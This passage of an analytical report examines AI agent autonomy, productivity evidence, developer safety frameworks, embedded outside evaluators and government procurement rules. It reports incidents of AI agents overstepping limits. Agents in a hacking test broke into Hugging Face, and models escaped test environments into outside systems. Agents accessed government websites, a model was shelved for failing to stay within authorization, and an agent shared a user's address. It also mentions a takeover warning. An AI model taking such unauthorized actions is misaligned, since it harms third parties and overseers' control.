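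METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, an average of 31%. If the programmer withholds those three from the trial, the measured saving is 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, fills in the missing work with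 values chosen to favour a large effect and estimates a speed-up of about 20%.

Trials in other jobs have the same basic design. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes experiments that encourage one group of workers to use generative AI and give the other group no access. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), an agent helped administrators manage the rules on who may sign in to a company's systems, and their accuracy rose by 48% on average. The administrators still made the decisions, and the researchers left the balance between autonomy and oversight to future work.

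*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses "agentic" to describe a kind of task, not what the AI could do without permission. AI raised the earnings of consultants, data analysts and managers by $0.83 a minute on non-agentic tasks but by only $0.18 on agentic ones, and the latter gain is not statistically different from zero. Because the study did not compare levels of autonomy, the smaller gain on agentic tasks is not evidence against autonomy.

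### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging it adds them to the product.

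Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month by April 2026, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. To separate the effect of AI from changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The estimated average effect of adoption ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

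Quality seemed to hold up on the available measures. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, but the share that undid earlier changes didn't rise. Because each developer submitted more, though, reversals per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level. A steady failure rate can therefore still mean more harm. He and colleagues also note that their measures miss service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain.

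The company put no limit on AI spending. Its bill for Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The study did not measure whether the extra code earned the company anything.

### From writing code to winning users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined how much of the extra code reaches users. They tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared most of them with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

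| Measure of output | Multiple of output before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. In their model, more code can't easily replace that work. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the stage before it produces 1% more, and let σ measure how easily extra input can replace human effort. If σ is below 1, even unlimited input from the earlier stage can multiply output by no more than

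(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

The estimated elasticity of substitution between code and human work at the next stage (σ) is 0.25, so more code is a poor substitute for human work. If the two had equal weight in production (θ = 0.5), unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only 26% unless people also did more work there.

This explanation partly supports the downward argument, because if human review limits output, a firm may have much to gain by removing it. But the model assumes that AI output is worthless until someone reviews it, except where a stage is fully automated, so it can't show whether removing review would benefit the firm once errors are counted.

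Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen in any of the four. If firms that relied heavily on AI were taking users from established rivals, we might expect new apps as a group to attract more use, so this is some evidence against a large shift of business, though not strong evidence. Established firms may have won users by improving their existing apps, and the data leave out software that companies buy or build for internal use. The data also don't show how much freedom each app's makers gave their agents.

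### Why flat profits don't settle the question

In May and June 2026, McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations' use of AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Across all respondents, 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, compared with 39% in *The state of AI in 2025* (McKinsey, 2025).

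The rise in agents was reported for large organisations, while the flat earnings figure covers all organisations, so earnings could have improved at the large organisations that adopted agents and worsened elsewhere. Respondents also gave their own estimates, and McKinsey advises companies on using AI.

Competition could keep profits flat even if agents save money. Suppose ten retailers each save $2,000 a week by using refund agents, then cut their prices until the saving is gone. None earns more than before, but a retailer that kept its old costs would have to match the lower prices and earn $2,000 a week less. Profits could therefore stay flat whether firms are under strong pressure to adopt agents or the agents save nothing. To tell which is true, a researcher would have to compare firms that adopted agents with firms in the same market that did not.

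The survey does record one way that suppliers lost business. Of the respondents, 32% said their organisations had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. But the suppliers lost those sales to their own customers, and there is no sign that caution about autonomy was the reason.

### What extra autonomy adds

The most direct figure on autonomy comes from Anthropic, which sells it. In its August announcement, the company said that among Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted auto mode, its automated review, users of the mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). It did not explain how it made the comparison.

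People chose for themselves whether to use auto mode, so the whole difference could come from who chose it. Suppose fast developers ship 20 pull requests a month and slow ones ship 10, whichever mode they use. If half of auto mode users are fast but only a fifth of other users are, auto mode users average 15 and the others average 12. Auto mode users then ship 25% more, even though the mode has no effect.

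Other research makes this kind of sorting plausible. At He and colleagues' company, early adopters of AI were already far more productive than other developers before adopting it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the autonomy given to agents varied much more between developers than between activities. For instance, 13% of developers let the agent work independently even on planning, and 12% supervised it closely even on testing. The choice of a permissive setting may therefore depend more on the developer than on the work.

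What the 25% measures also depends on the comparison group. Auto mode gave less autonomy to users who switched from full auto-approve. If Anthropic compared them with people still using full auto-approve, the 25% would not measure the value of extra autonomy, even if auto mode caused it.

The experience of Anthropic's customers suggests how autonomy could raise output. Approving prompts takes time, and the agent sits idle while it waits for an answer. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m., left it running until 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. If the agent had needed permission at 10:15 p.m., it might have done nothing until morning. Vorwerck doesn't say whether the pull requests were any good or how long a person spent checking them.

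Demirer and colleagues' figures for different kinds of agent offer some further evidence. Agents that developers supervised in real time added about 109% to commits, while agents that worked alone added about 34%. For the most active quarter of developers, the figures were 62% and 7%. Many developers used both kinds, so the figures don't compare two levels of oversight on the same work. The figure for agents working alone also has no control group, and it overstates what those agents added if developers gave them work they would have done themselves. Even when agents worked alone, people reviewed the finished pull requests before merging them.

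The company that He and colleagues studied did reduce human approval, but any effect of this change on output can't be separated from the rest of the estimated gain. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Without this change, code might have piled up waiting for reviewers, or the company might have assigned more people to review.

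A trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba comes closer to the refund agent. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on the shopping site Taobao. An agent handled some standard requests, and people could intervene. Service became faster, with no material change in quality. This supports deploying an agent with human backup, but it isn't evidence for removing the backup.

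Measuring the value of autonomy requires varying how much of it an agent has. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) does this in a simulated supply chain, using five levels of instructions that range from leaving every decision to the user to working independently while the user only watches. It measures costs and how much of the demand each part of the chain can fill. However, the study varies the agent's instructions rather than its permissions, and the simulated customers can't switch to a competitor.

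A retail chain could run a real experiment by randomly giving its shops refund limits of $50, $100 or $500 and recording wages, fraud and wrongful refusals. To learn whether faster refunds win customers, it would have to give every shop in a town the same limit, because shops in the same town can take customers from each other. If two shops started with the same number of customers and 60 switched from the one with a low limit to the one with a high limit, the shops would end up 120 customers apart, although the chain had gained none.

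### Where users keep the check

Some users accept slower work to keep a check on what their agents do. In Gusto's own analysis, auto mode had blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026. The Gusto engineer who still approves each action on live infrastructure works in bursts of about 20 minutes, so he has little use for agents that run all night. He chooses his setting by weighing the time he would save against how bad a mistake could be.

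These engineers added checks where they expected the most harm. A company that removed staff or approvals and later restored them would provide stronger evidence, because it could compare its costs under both arrangements. But it might have restored them because of one embarrassing failure, not because autonomy had cost more than it saved.

The McKinsey survey also gives little reason to think that the most successful companies simply remove human oversight. Tinkoff and colleagues identify a group of "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of their organisation's earnings to AI and call its value significant. These respondents were more likely than others to say their organisations had worked out when a person needs to check a model's output and were working to prevent unauthorised actions by AI. The group contains only 92 people, and profitable companies may just have more money for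 such work.

### Gains that arrive late

Today's modest results may be a poor guide to the eventual gains. At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, but in one analysis it reached 1.51 times the earlier level after three months and 1.99 times after nine. A trial lasting a few weeks would miss most of such a gain. He and colleagues compare this gradual rise with that from the computers businesses bought between the 1970s and the 1990s, which raised productivity only after companies had reorganised their work and trained their staff.

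McKinsey's findings on high performers fit the same explanation. Nearly three-quarters of high performers said they had fundamentally redesigned how work is done because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. That share had risen from 55% a year earlier, but high performers still made up about 6% of all respondents. If redesign turns AI into profit, it had not yet done so for a much larger share of organisations.

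The gains may also stay concentrated in certain kinds of work. In code projects that the company had started since 2022, AI raised output by an estimated 44%, according to He and colleagues, but in older projects the estimate was a statistically insignificant 12%. A retailer whose refund agent has to work with a 15-year-old payment system may see a gain closer to the smaller one. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, which is by far the most advanced use of generative AI.

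The reason the gains grow also matters for competition. In a study by He and colleagues, output rose with each developer's accumulated use, though they couldn't separate this from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues saw the effect among Claude Code's earliest users jump when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and they mostly credit better models. If they are right, a cautious firm can catch up by subscribing later. If practice matters more, a late starter will trail its rivals for months, which gives firms a stronger reason to hurry. Either way, a firm can start using an agent while still approving its actions.

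### When firms only believe that autonomy pays

Firms act on the advantage they expect, which may be larger than the real one. In the earlier game, a retailer that bears 12 of the harm it causes does best by keeping its clerk. If both retailers wrongly believe that 10 in customer profit is at stake instead of 6, each expects to gain 2 if it alone drops its clerk (4 plus 10, minus 12), so both do. Neither wins customers, and each loses 8 (4 minus 12). A retailer that brought its clerk back would lose only 6, but it expects that it would lose 10, so neither does.

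Experience may not correct such a mistake. Before METR's first trial, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing tasks both with and without it, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, though it had slowed them down. A manager who has moved every refund to an agent has even less evidence, because clerks no longer handle any comparable refunds.

Executives' forecasts have also been too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the next year. A year later, 14% reported that it had, but 39% expected cuts in the following year. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys. These forecasts are about jobs rather than winning business from rivals, but they show that expectations of AI can stay high even after earlier forecasts prove wrong.

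Some companies have acted on high expectations by requiring staff to use AI. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Such an order doesn't by itself loosen an agent's permissions, but it can put pressure on the people who check the agent's work. At the company He and colleagues studied, the executive's target was more pull requests, not less review. But the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with a comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

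## What AI developers have copied from each other

A company that orders its staff to use AI agents usually starts from the settings and rules that the developer supplies. If developers loosen these because their rivals have, the companies using the agents may also let them do more on their own. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they announce much of what they do, so the order of their public moves is fairly easy to establish. It is harder to tell whether one company copied another or both responded to the same pressure.

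| Practice | First to announce it | Who followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written policy on dangerous capabilities | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 3 and 8 months |
| A clause allowing weaker safeguards if a rival lacks them | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | 6 months |
| Automated review in a coding tool | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, whose staff used it widely by April 2026 | Weeks, if OpenAI followed at all |
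| A promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company | Anthropic, September 12, 2026 | OpenAI | Same day |

### Safety frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first prominent safety framework. In these frameworks, a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test its models for, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework later took the same approach.

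The timing fits imitation, but the companies had other reasons to publish. The British government had asked leading developers for their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, was encouraging developers to adopt such policies. Google DeepMind published its framework days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised governments they would each publish one. OpenAI (2024) released an update on its safety practices as part of that summit. DiMaggio and Powell's coercive and normative routes may therefore explain as much of the spread as copying does.

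The frameworks had a similar structure but made different promises. Anthropic committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models, while Google DeepMind called its first version exploratory. Outsiders could see that a company had published a framework but couldn't easily check whether the company followed it. As with the chemical industry's codes, it was much easier to copy the document than the practice.

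Also, the frameworks mainly govern which models a company trains and releases. A developer could follow its framework and still sell an agent that issues refunds without human approval.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar provision since October 2024.

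The clause could spread carelessness. If three developers have it and a fourth has no framework, a single reckless release by the fourth would free the other three to lower their safeguards. But the threat of that response might also restrain a developer that hoped to gain by being the only careless one, as in the repeated game between the two retailers. It would do little to restrain a developer that planned to skip safeguards whatever its rivals did.

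The clause permits OpenAI to loosen its safeguards but doesn't loosen them by itself. An announcement that OpenAI had used the clause would be much stronger evidence of a race to the bottom.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the clearest case of a developer making a precaution depend on its position relative to competitors.

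The new policy relies more on published risk reports, which outsiders can criticise. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Such a review can embarrass a company but doesn't oblige it to stop.

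### Pauses after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from July 11 to 13 and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

Other disclosures followed. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that two outside testing partners had found cases of its models exceeding a test's intended limits. Anthropic revealed that Claude models had escaped test environments and entered outside organisations' real systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes "a wave of admissions" after the Hugging Face attack. Once one company had admitted a failure, its rivals may have found it less damaging to admit theirs, or riskier to hide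 them.

Both companies also paused some work. In August OpenAI said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests and some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed public information on the websites of the SEC and the Census Bureau, and it paused more of its work with its most capable models.

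All these pauses came after incidents, and OpenAI's first pause came after the victim had gone public. They fit the first premise of the upward argument, that failures hurt the firm responsible, but pausing after an incident is too late to protect whoever suffers the first failure. The pauses are also weak evidence that the companies copied each other, because each had its own incidents to respond to.

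OpenAI's decision to shelve a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is better evidence of restraint. On September 28 a safety executive said the model "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI found this problem in its own tests, before a public release. Waiting also put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 that same day and a stronger model, Opus 5.5, six days earlier, according to its *Release notes* (2026).

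But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and another public failure that autumn could have been very expensive. One decision doesn't show whether the company would have done the same before the Hugging Face attack. The public record may also understate how often companies hold back models, because a company that drops an unsafe model in normal times has little reason to announce it.

The pauses didn't stop companies from selling agents that do more alone. The day after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI launched a personal agent that runs on GPT-6 Astra. A columnist for the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) points out that developers can keep racing to sell such products while they pause work on their most advanced models.

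### Coding tools and personal agents

Anthropic and OpenAI added automated review to Claude Code and Codex within weeks of each other. That is little time to copy, build and test such a system, so they may well have developed it in parallel. Each also had its own reason to build it, because its users had given their agents broad standing permissions.

Personal agents are a second case. They work through a user's email, calendar and other accounts, and keep working when the user is away. Four companies released one within about ten weeks.

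| Agent | Release in 2026 | What it can do without asking each time | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI's Grok Bot | August 11 | Carry out tasks in the user's apps | Actions that the bot refers to the user |
| Meta's Muse | September | Actions the user has set to "allow always" | Purchases, and actions without standing permission |
| OpenAI's dots | September 29 | Research in connected apps, without changing anything | Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, and actions that OpenAI's or the user's rules reserve |
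| Anthropic's Claude Duet | October 21 (preview) | Check accounts and prepare briefings | Sending messages, paying, signing and deleting |

The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that observers saw dots as a response to Muse, which had gained an estimated 2.8 million downloads in two weeks. The products were similar enough that OpenAI's finance chief accidentally called dots "Muse" in an interview. But a company is unlikely to build such an agent from scratch in a month. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), for example, describes an internal prototype that spread through the company before the public release. Rivals are more likely to have hurried their launches or borrowed features than to have started work in response.

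Developers had a good reason to hurry. Von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that an agent connected to someone's bank, calendar and email is much harder to leave than a chatbot. If so, a developer that waits a few months may lose customers for years. This weakens the argument that companies competing for a flow of customers can be more patient than those racing for a single prize.

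Developers' hurry doesn't seem to have led them to drop approval for the riskiest actions. Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked?* reports that Duet can't trade securities or move money between accounts, even if the user agrees. Programs also review the actions Duet proposes, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*, so it combines manual approval with automated review. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can only read when they work in the background, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. In November OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay for things after a face or fingerprint check. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) compares this check to the one Muse uses.

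OpenAI had a similar rule long before Muse existed. Futurism's *OpenAI's Agent Has a Problem* describes Operator, a web-browsing agent from January 2025 that was meant to ask before submitting an order or sending an email. After nearly two years of competition, OpenAI still had its agents ask before making purchases.

OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*. Exame's columnist notes that Cue, an agent from Manus, can already spend within a budget its user has authorised. These limits resemble the retailer's $100 refund limit, except that the consumer sets them. If OpenAI goes ahead, it could be copying Manus, or it could have found that people dislike scanning their faces to make small purchases.

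An approval rule also doesn't show what users permit in practice. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes Matt Robb, a YouTuber who asked Muse to sell some items online. He expected it to check with him before sharing his home address, but he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time", which switched him from manual approval to auto-approve without his realising it. The agent sent his address to everyone who made an offer. Two developers could publish identical rules and still give their users very different protection if one made it easier to choose "allow always" by mistake.

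### Evaluators inside the company

In an essay of September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day, including "employee-like access" for the evaluators. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord with a vaguer pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

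Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties.

Anthropic's later arrangement with METR is closer to the original promise. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It gave up the right to block what METR publishes, though it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of how its models are built. METR can then say publicly whether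 it thinks a removal was justified. METR takes no payment for its work with developers but does accept free access to their models, according to its *Featured Research*.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, nine weeks after Altman's pledge. A newsletter by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
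- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff OpenAI hasn't already approved.

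Staff may also hesitate to speak. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, though OpenAI disputes this.

OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to make the assessments deeper over time. Its terms have improved in at least one respect. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Under the November terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Altman's pledge therefore seems to have produced a change, though a smaller one than he promised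 or than Anthropic made.

The White House accord may have made it easier for OpenAI to do less than Altman had promised. The company presented the November agreements as part of its commitments under the accord and didn't mention his earlier promise. A shared minimum standard can improve the practices of the least careful firms, but it can also make it respectable for a firm that promised more to do only the minimum.

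Even generous access may not let outside investigators analyze all the evidence themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

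### Who gains from slowing down

In his essay, Amodei also called for developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He warned that within six to twelve months a misaligned group of more powerful agents might be able to take control of the internet. As Exame's columnist notes, he acknowledged that an agreement to slow down would be hard to verify and that its members would be tempted to break it.

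In February, Anthropic abandoned its own promise to pause, and in September it asked for a joint slowdown. It may have been trying to escape a prisoner's dilemma. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions, which put them under pressure to keep releasing better models. A company in that position could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone.

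Others see regulation as a way for established companies to burden their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would hurt start-ups. If every developer had to pay $10 million a year for outside audits, the audits would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earned $10 billion and 20% at one that earned $50 million. Mills also notes that leading developers risk losing customers to companies whose models anyone can download and run, often at lower cost. A rule that kept those models off the market would protect the leaders' sales.

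Amazon's treatment of Muse shows how difficult it can be to separate concern for users' privacy and security from the desire to block a competitor. Amazon cited privacy and security when it blocked the agent from shopping on its site, but it was also steering customers toward its own assistant, Alexa. Its concerns about how Muse handled passwords could be valid even if it also wanted to keep a competitor out.

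The design of a proposal is easier to judge than the motives behind it. Smaller rivals could catch up if only the leading developers slowed down, whereas the leaders would keep their advantage if every developer had to stop at its current level. Embedding evaluators has so far placed burdens on Anthropic and OpenAI without requiring anything of start-ups, so it is hard to explain as an attack on smaller competitors. That charge would be stronger if the two companies asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every developer, whatever its size.

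## What buyers write into contracts

Altman's pledge and the White House accord were voluntary, so a developer that did less than it had promised broke no contract. A customer can make a precaution binding by requiring it as a condition of sale. Suppose a supermarket group wants refund agents for 2,000 shops and will consider only agents that log every payment and let a manager stop them immediately. If the two features cost $50 a month per agent, every bid rises by about that much. A vendor can't undercut the others by leaving the features out, because the group won't consider its bid.

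A purchaser can set a minimum standard without any new law by writing a condition into its contracts, but only if vendors would rather meet the condition than lose the business. A corner shop that made the same demand would get no reply. The purchaser must also be able to check that the vendor has complied. A supermarket group can test a stop button in an afternoon, but it can't easily test a promise that the vendor "monitors the agent carefully", so a careless vendor can make that promise too.

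Other customers benefit only if vendors keep one standard for everyone. Suppose a vendor supplies 10,000 agents, 2,000 of them to the supermarket group. Including the log and the stop button in the other 8,000 would cost $400,000 a month. If maintaining a separate version without them would cost $500,000 a month, the vendor will include them for everyone. If it would cost $300,000, only the group will get them. A small shop whose agent comes with a stop button still doesn't have to assign anyone to watch the agent.

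### What quality and environmental certificates achieved

Large buyers have spread standards this way before. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 9000, on quality management, and ISO 14001, on environmental management. Outside auditors certify companies that follow them, and some customers buy only from certified suppliers.

Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002), in *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*, studied ISO 9000 certificates in 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. They identified governments and foreign multinationals, both large buyers, as the main sources of pressure to certify. They also found that certificates spread between countries that traded heavily with each other, and between countries with similar positions in world trade. They attributed the second pattern to learning and competitive imitation.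 Rivalry and buyers' demands therefore both seem to have encouraged certification.

In *Racing to the Bottom?*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) examined whether trade weakens environmental practice, using data on 108 countries over seven years. They found that trade encouraged firms to adopt the ISO 14001 environmental standard when their country's main export markets had already adopted it. Exporting more did not by itself lead firms to certify. The study counts certificates by country, so it can't show which contracts, if any, led a particular company to seek one.

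A certificate is useful to a buyer only if certified firms perform better. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 California companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001, a certifiable quality standard, with similar companies that did not. Adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those with ISO 14001 certificates cut their emissions more than others. Better-run companies may be more likely to seek certificates. Both studies tried to allow for this, but neither could assign certificates at random. The chemical industry's certification scheme, which also audited procedures, had no detectable effect.

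ISO/IEC 42001, an AI standard published in December 2023, requires a certified organisation to have a process for assessing and managing the risks of its AI systems, but it does not list actions that need human approval. A retailer could let its agent pay every refund without human approval and still be certified if it had assessed the risk and documented its decision. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

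### What American agencies must do

The US government buys enough software to set minimum standards for AI agents. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how federal agencies operate, issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21 requires extra care with "high-impact AI", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes by its potential effects on people's rights or safety. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the category combines two from the Biden administration, and agencies must still test and monitor such systems and allow for human intervention.

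Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* lists the memorandum's seven minimum practices, one of which is to ensure human oversight "commensurate with the risks the use case presents". This wording leaves each agency to decide how much an AI agent may do alone. An agency could, for example, have an official approve every denial of a benefit but check only a sample of address changes. The memorandum binds agencies, not vendors. Agencies must stop or pause a high-impact system that doesn't comply, according to the National Law Review, but they can waive the minimum practices if they publish the waiver and the reason.

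The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, applied the memorandum to job applications in August 2026. Under its guidance, OPM generally doesn't consider a use of AI high-impact if an official independently reviews the applicant's record before deciding, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*. If the official approves the AI's output without reviewing the record, the use is high-impact and the minimum practices apply.

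That is a better test than counting approvals because it depends on what the person did before approving. But it is hard to enforce, since a signature looks the same whether or not the official read the file. The same guidance encourages agencies to use more AI and to cut average hiring time to 80 days, which could leave officials less time to read.

### What the government asks of vendors

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that other agencies use to buy goods and services. On October 19, 2026, it put into effect a clause for products built on large language models, the type of AI model behind most current agents. The clause covers agentic systems as well as chatbots and document tools, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

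The vendor's system must give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", as quoted in MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. If the system takes agentic steps, it must also provide a summary of those it records, including in an audit trail that administrators can retrieve.

These terms require vendors to make oversight possible, but they don't require agencies to exercise it. An AI agent that paid refunds for a federal agency without approval could comply if staff could stop it and trace what it had done. Any requirement that a person approve payments would have to come from M-25-21 or the agency's own rules.

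The requirement also became weaker during drafting. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), did not include the words "commercially reasonable". It required summaries to cover the agent's decision points, the reasons for choosing one model over another, and direct links to sources. The final version requires a summary of the steps that the system records, so there may be little to disclose if an agent keeps few records.

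GSA also narrowed the clause's scope. The final version applies only when a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and handles government data directly, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). It generally doesn't cover a contractor that uses an agent for its own invoices. The government's purchasing power therefore affects the agents it buys more than those its suppliers use.

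The clause requires a vendor to report a material violation within 72 hours of learning of it, and it lets the government suspend use of the model at any time. But GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its regulations, so it remains policy only until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains. New GSA solicitations must include the clause, while contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts.

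A small vendor may also be unable to make its own suppliers comply with the conditions a large buyer imposes on it. *GSA’s New AI Clause*, an analysis of the March draft by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a hypothetical 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The draft would have made the company answerable for the AI developer behind its tool, even though it had accepted that developer's terms by clicking a button and couldn't negotiate them. GSA later changed the duty to "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors.

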